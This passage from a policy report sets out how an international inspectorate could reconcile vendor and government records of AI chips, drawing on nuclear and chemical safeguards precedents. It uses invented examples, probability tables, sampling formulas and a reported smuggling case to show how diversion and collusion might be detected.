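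In the second year, Norland starts with its corrected stock of 183,000. The 6,000 chips in transit arrive, vendors deliver another 150,000, and documents account for 9,000 re-exports and retirements. The expected stock is now 330,000, and Norland declares 326,500. The new residual is 3,500, about 1% of the expected stock. This looks like an improvement only because the balance began with Norland's own figure, which already excluded the 4,000 chips missing from the first year. The cumulative residual is 7,500.

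The IAEA evaluates running totals of this kind for nuclear material. They are useful because random clerical errors should partly cancel over the years, whereas steady diversion would keep adding to the total. A repeated honest mistake would also add to it, so a growing total is a reason to investigate but does not identify the cause.

### How much a mismatch proves

The balance shows how many chips are missing, but not how likely it is that someone diverted them. To estimate that probability, the inspector needs to know how often honestly kept records disagree.

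Take 1,000 reporting lines, where a line is one vendor's deliveries to one customer in a year. Assume that 5% of the lines hide diversion and that 90% of those show a mismatch. Then assume either that 70% of honest lines also show a mismatch, which is close to the OPCW's discrepancy rate for transfers above the threshold, or that only 5% do:

| Invented example | Lines | Mismatches if 70% of honest lines disagree | Mismatches if 5% of honest lines disagree |
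|---|---|---|---|
| Lines hiding diversion | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Honest lines | 950 | 665 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 710 | 92.5 |
| Probability that a mismatch hides diversion | | 45 ÷ 710 = 6% | 45 ÷ 92.5 = 49% |

This is Bayes' rule, and it can also be written with the percentages:

probability of diversion = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × innocent mismatch rate)

If 70% of the lines without diversion mismatch for innocent reasons, a mismatch raises the probability of diversion from 5% to only about 6%, and the inspector has 710 lines to investigate. If only 5% of them do, about half of the mismatches involve diversion.

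The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of lines hide diversion, and nothing in the record of the older regimes tells us the true share for chips. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed share of lines hiding diversion | Probability after a mismatch, 70% innocent rate | Probability after a mismatch, 5% innocent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 15% |
| 5% | 6% | 49% |
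| 20% | 24% | 82% |

Two governments could therefore agree on all the data and still disagree about Norland. With an innocent rate of 5%, a government that initially put the chance of cheating at 1% would still think Norland was probably honest, while one that started at 20% would think it was probably cheating. The inspectorate can avoid taking sides by reporting how much more often a mismatch occurs on a diverting line than on an honest one, because that ratio doesn't depend on prior suspicion. It is 18 in the better case (90% divided by 5%) and about 1.3 in the worse one.

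Agreement between the records is also informative. In the worse case, 290 lines match and 5 of them hide diversion, so a match lowers the probability of diversion from 5% to 1.7%. Noisy records can therefore be more useful for reassuring an inspector than for supporting an accusation, provided that the 90% figure is right. That figure would be lower if cheats could make their paperwork agree.

The OPCW's 70% is probably the mismatch rate before follow-up. Explanations could lower that rate for innocent lines, which is the main reason to spend money on reconciliation. But a cheat can send false explanations too. Suppose follow-up reduces the innocent mismatches from 665 to 47.5, and false documents clear 15 of the 45 guilty ones. The probability that a line still unexplained is guilty is then 30 out of 77.5, or 39%, instead of the 49% it would be if false documents cleared none.

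The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests on nuclear material at a small value, such as 1%. At that rate, the probability in the example would be 83%. But those tests allow for measurement error, not data-entry errors such as a wrong country code, so tests on chip records are unlikely to do as well without a great deal of clerical work.

### Errors that cancel and tolerances that add up

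Comparing only national totals can hide large errors. Imagine a different year in which Norland's total agrees exactly with the vendors':

| Owner (all figures invented) | Vendors' figure | Declared figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| University network | 20,000 | 26,000 | +6,000 |
| Defence contractor | 30,000 | 24,000 | −6,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 140,000 | 0 |

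The university and the cloud company have both listed the 6,000 chips that the university rents from the company, and the contractor has left out 6,000 of its own. The university's honest mistake offsets the contractor's omission, which may have been deliberate, without any coordination between them. The original residual of 4,000 is also a net figure. If someone in Norland had counted 10,000 chips twice, the number missing would be 14,000.

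Comparing each line separately would reveal both differences, but it creates a second weakness if every line has its own tolerance. Suppose Norland has 12 reporting lines and the inspectorate ignores differences of up to 1,000 chips on each. Norland could leave 1,000 chips off every line, hiding 12,000 without exceeding any tolerance. If the inspectorate compared new deliveries every quarter and kept the same tolerance, Norland could hide 48,000 chips a year.

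Nuclear inspectors face a similar trick, which the IAEA calls diversion into shipper/receiver difference. Someone removes a little material from a transfer and hopes the loss will pass for a normal difference between the shipper's and receiver's scales. The agency tests whether individual differences are significant and also checks their trends and running totals.

A chip inspectorate needs a tolerance for the whole country as well as for each line, and the national tolerance should be much smaller than the sum of the line tolerances. If honest errors on the 12 lines are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) the typical error on one line. A national tolerance of 3,500 chips would then be roughly as strict as a tolerance of 1,000 on one line. Norland could still hide up to 3,500 chips, instead of the 12,000 that the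 line tolerances alone would allow.

Serial numbers remove much of the need for tolerances, because the inspectorate can match chips one by one across both lists. It would use a tolerance only to decide which unmatched chips to pursue first. It would also notice at once that the university and the cloud company had declared the same 6,000 chips.

### A procedure built from the precedents

The agreement should first fix one counting unit, since the OPCW's records don't match when one state reports a mixture and the other reports its ingredients. A vendor can also be inconsistent about what it counts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that NVIDIA would count its Rubin processors by the die (a piece of silicon) instead of by the package that holds the dies, so a rack with 72 packages would be called the "NVL144". In January 2026, however, SiliconANGLE (2026) described the rack as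 the NVL72, with 72 processors. If a state and a vendor used different conventions, one count would be twice the other even if no chips were missing.

The package would be a sensible unit if each one had a serial number. Epoch AI, a research group, instead counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each model's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. This unit helps judge how serious a residual is, because 4,000 missing TPUv7s are equivalent to about 9,200 H100s. But it is a poor unit for matching records, because a loss of 2,300 H100s would look the same as a loss of 1,000 TPUv7s.

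For orders of more than 1,000 chips, the seller and the importing government would each notify the inspectorate 30 days before shipment, as the exporting and importing governments must for Schedule 1 chemicals. The inspectorate would add up smaller orders by the same buyer so that nobody could avoid giving notice by splitting a large order. In Norland's case, the inspectorate would have known from the notices to expect late deliveries, and it might not have needed to ask about the 6,000 chips in transit.

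The buyer's first report would copy the seller's serial numbers and product codes, just as receivers of nuclear material copy the shipper's values. Copying would make the two records easy to pair, but it would not confirm what is in the boxes. The buyer would therefore scan the chips during installation and report any differences separately. Gilligan and colleagues also recommend that nuclear facilities use a single set of material codes throughout a state's accounting system. Chip owners would benefit from the same rule, because each translation between product names could introduce a mistake.

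The state would have to file its declaration, including serial numbers for exported and retired chips, before seeing the vendors' figures. Iraq appears to have adjusted its account of growth media to fit a total it knew the inspectors had. The inspectorate would also keep the original figures after any correction.

An invented timetable might look like this:

| Days after the closing date | Step |
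|---|---|
| 30 | Vendors and the state file their records separately |
| 40 | The inspectorate matches serial numbers, first by software and then by hand |
| 45 | It sends vendors and the state the unmatched entries that concern them |
| 105 | Replies are due, with documents |
| 115 | The inspectorate calculates the residual and requests access |
| 125 | Inspectors visit the last recorded addresses of the missing chips |

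The 60-day deadline for replies comes from the additional protocol. In this example, a missing reply would count as no explanation, and the case would go to the next step.

Nuclear safeguards also offer precedents for the route to an inspection. The additional protocol provides for complementary access, and comprehensive safeguards agreements allow the IAEA to make a special inspection, after consulting the state, if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. For chips, inspectors should have a right of access to the warehouses of traders and resellers, which the OPCW cannot routinely enter, even if the importer does not admit that it received the goods.

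The inspectorate would next look up the serial numbers of Norland's missing 4,000 chips. Suppose 2,500 went to one reseller and the rest to 60 small buyers. Inspectors visit the reseller first and find 700 chips in a storeroom, which the company had treated as stock for sale and not reported. Its books show that it sold the other 1,800 to a firm that has since closed. The residual falls to 3,300. The inspectorate can now try to trace that firm, but it still doesn't know whether the 1,800 chips are in Norland.

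That would justify asking who owned the firm, where its deliveries went, and whether those serial numbers have appeared in another country's declaration, but it would not be enough to accuse Norland's government of anything.

### Secrecy and staff time

Vendors would object that their customer lists are valuable. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by not collecting prices, which it doesn't need to count chips, and by showing the state only the entries that fail to match. Baker and colleagues make confidentiality a central aim of AI verification and are particularly concerned about the theft of models, data and code. Delivery records contain none of these, so on that measure collecting them is less intrusive than monitoring what the chips are doing.

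Software could compare the two sides' serial numbers without showing the matching ones to the inspectorate's staff. Each side would encode its numbers with the same secret code, and the staff would decode only those without a match. The code has to stay secret because, if serial numbers follow a pattern and anyone can run the code, an official could encode every possible number and use the results to read the whole list.

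Governments may have a stronger objection, since a list of deliveries could reveal military data centres. The inspectorate could accept a coded location for a sensitive site and ask for the address only if chips delivered there went missing. That would avoid routine disclosure of the site, but inspectors could not check it at random. If a state had many such sites, others would have to take much of its declaration on trust.

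The cost in staff time depends mostly on how many records software can match. Epoch AI cites an NVIDIA disclosure that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. If those chips had travelled in lots of 500, there would have been 14,000 deliveries. Assume that each unmatched delivery takes four hours to resolve and that a member of staff works 1,800 hours a year:

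| Share matched by software | Deliveries left for staff | Hours | Staff needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, the IAEA's rate for foreign transfers | 10,500 | 42,000 | 23 |
| 95%, the IAEA's rate for domestic transfers | 700 | 2,800 | Fewer than 2 |

Resales would add deliveries, and the estimate leaves out inspectors and the time companies would spend scanning chips. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the clerical work would need a few hundred people at most. The objection is stronger for a small country whose safeguards office has two officials. Such a country may need help with software and training to meet a 60-day deadline.

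### When seller and buyer collude

The hardest objection to answer is that a dishonest seller and buyer can agree on the same false record. In the probability example, collusion might halve the share of diverting lines that show a mismatch, from 90% to 45%. If 5% of innocent lines still showed a mismatch, the probability that a mismatch indicated diversion would fall from 49% to 32%, and more than half of the diverted shipments would pass as matches.

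American prosecutors allege a scheme that would defeat much of the procedure above. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people for conspiring to send servers assembled in the United States to China. They include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The indictment covers technology worth about $2.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). It alleges that Sun helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a US official who was checking on goods that had already gone to China.

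Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (2026) adds that a company in Southeast Asia received the servers and produced fake paperwork. Workers reportedly used hair dryers to remove serial numbers from the real machines and put them on the dummies. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 2 November. The third defendant is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and has denied knowing about the operation.

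If the allegations are right, the seller's invoice, the buyer's records and the labels on the shelf could all have agreed, and a balance for the Southeast Asian country would have shown no residual. Reading serial numbers from labels is therefore not enough. Inspectors would have to switch machines on, check that the chips work and read their identifiers electronically.

They would not have to test every chip. The IAEA uses this formula to choose how many items to check:

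n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

N is the number of declared items, D is the number of false ones, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Suppose Norland had eliminated its residual by declaring 187,000 chips, 4,000 of them dummies. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy (β = 0.1), inspectors would need to test 108 chips chosen at random. With only 1,000 dummies, they would need to test 431. Both numbers are manageable, but the formula assumes that every chip in the country has an equal chance of selection and that inspectors recognise any dummy they test.

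Unannounced inspections also help, because it takes time to build dummies or borrow working chips. Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice. It can also inspect two or more facilities at about the same time, in case they are lending each other material to be counted twice. A chip inspectorate could count the chips in a reseller's warehouse and in its customer's data centre on the same day.

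Collusion on this scale needs people to forge papers, move labels and drive lorries, and any of them may talk. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their main layers of verification, partly because neither requires new technology. They also say it is unclear how well these would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A small group of well-paid smugglers might keep quiet for years. The random tests would still give inspectors a chance of finding the dummies, but only if the state let them into every building where it claimed to have chips.
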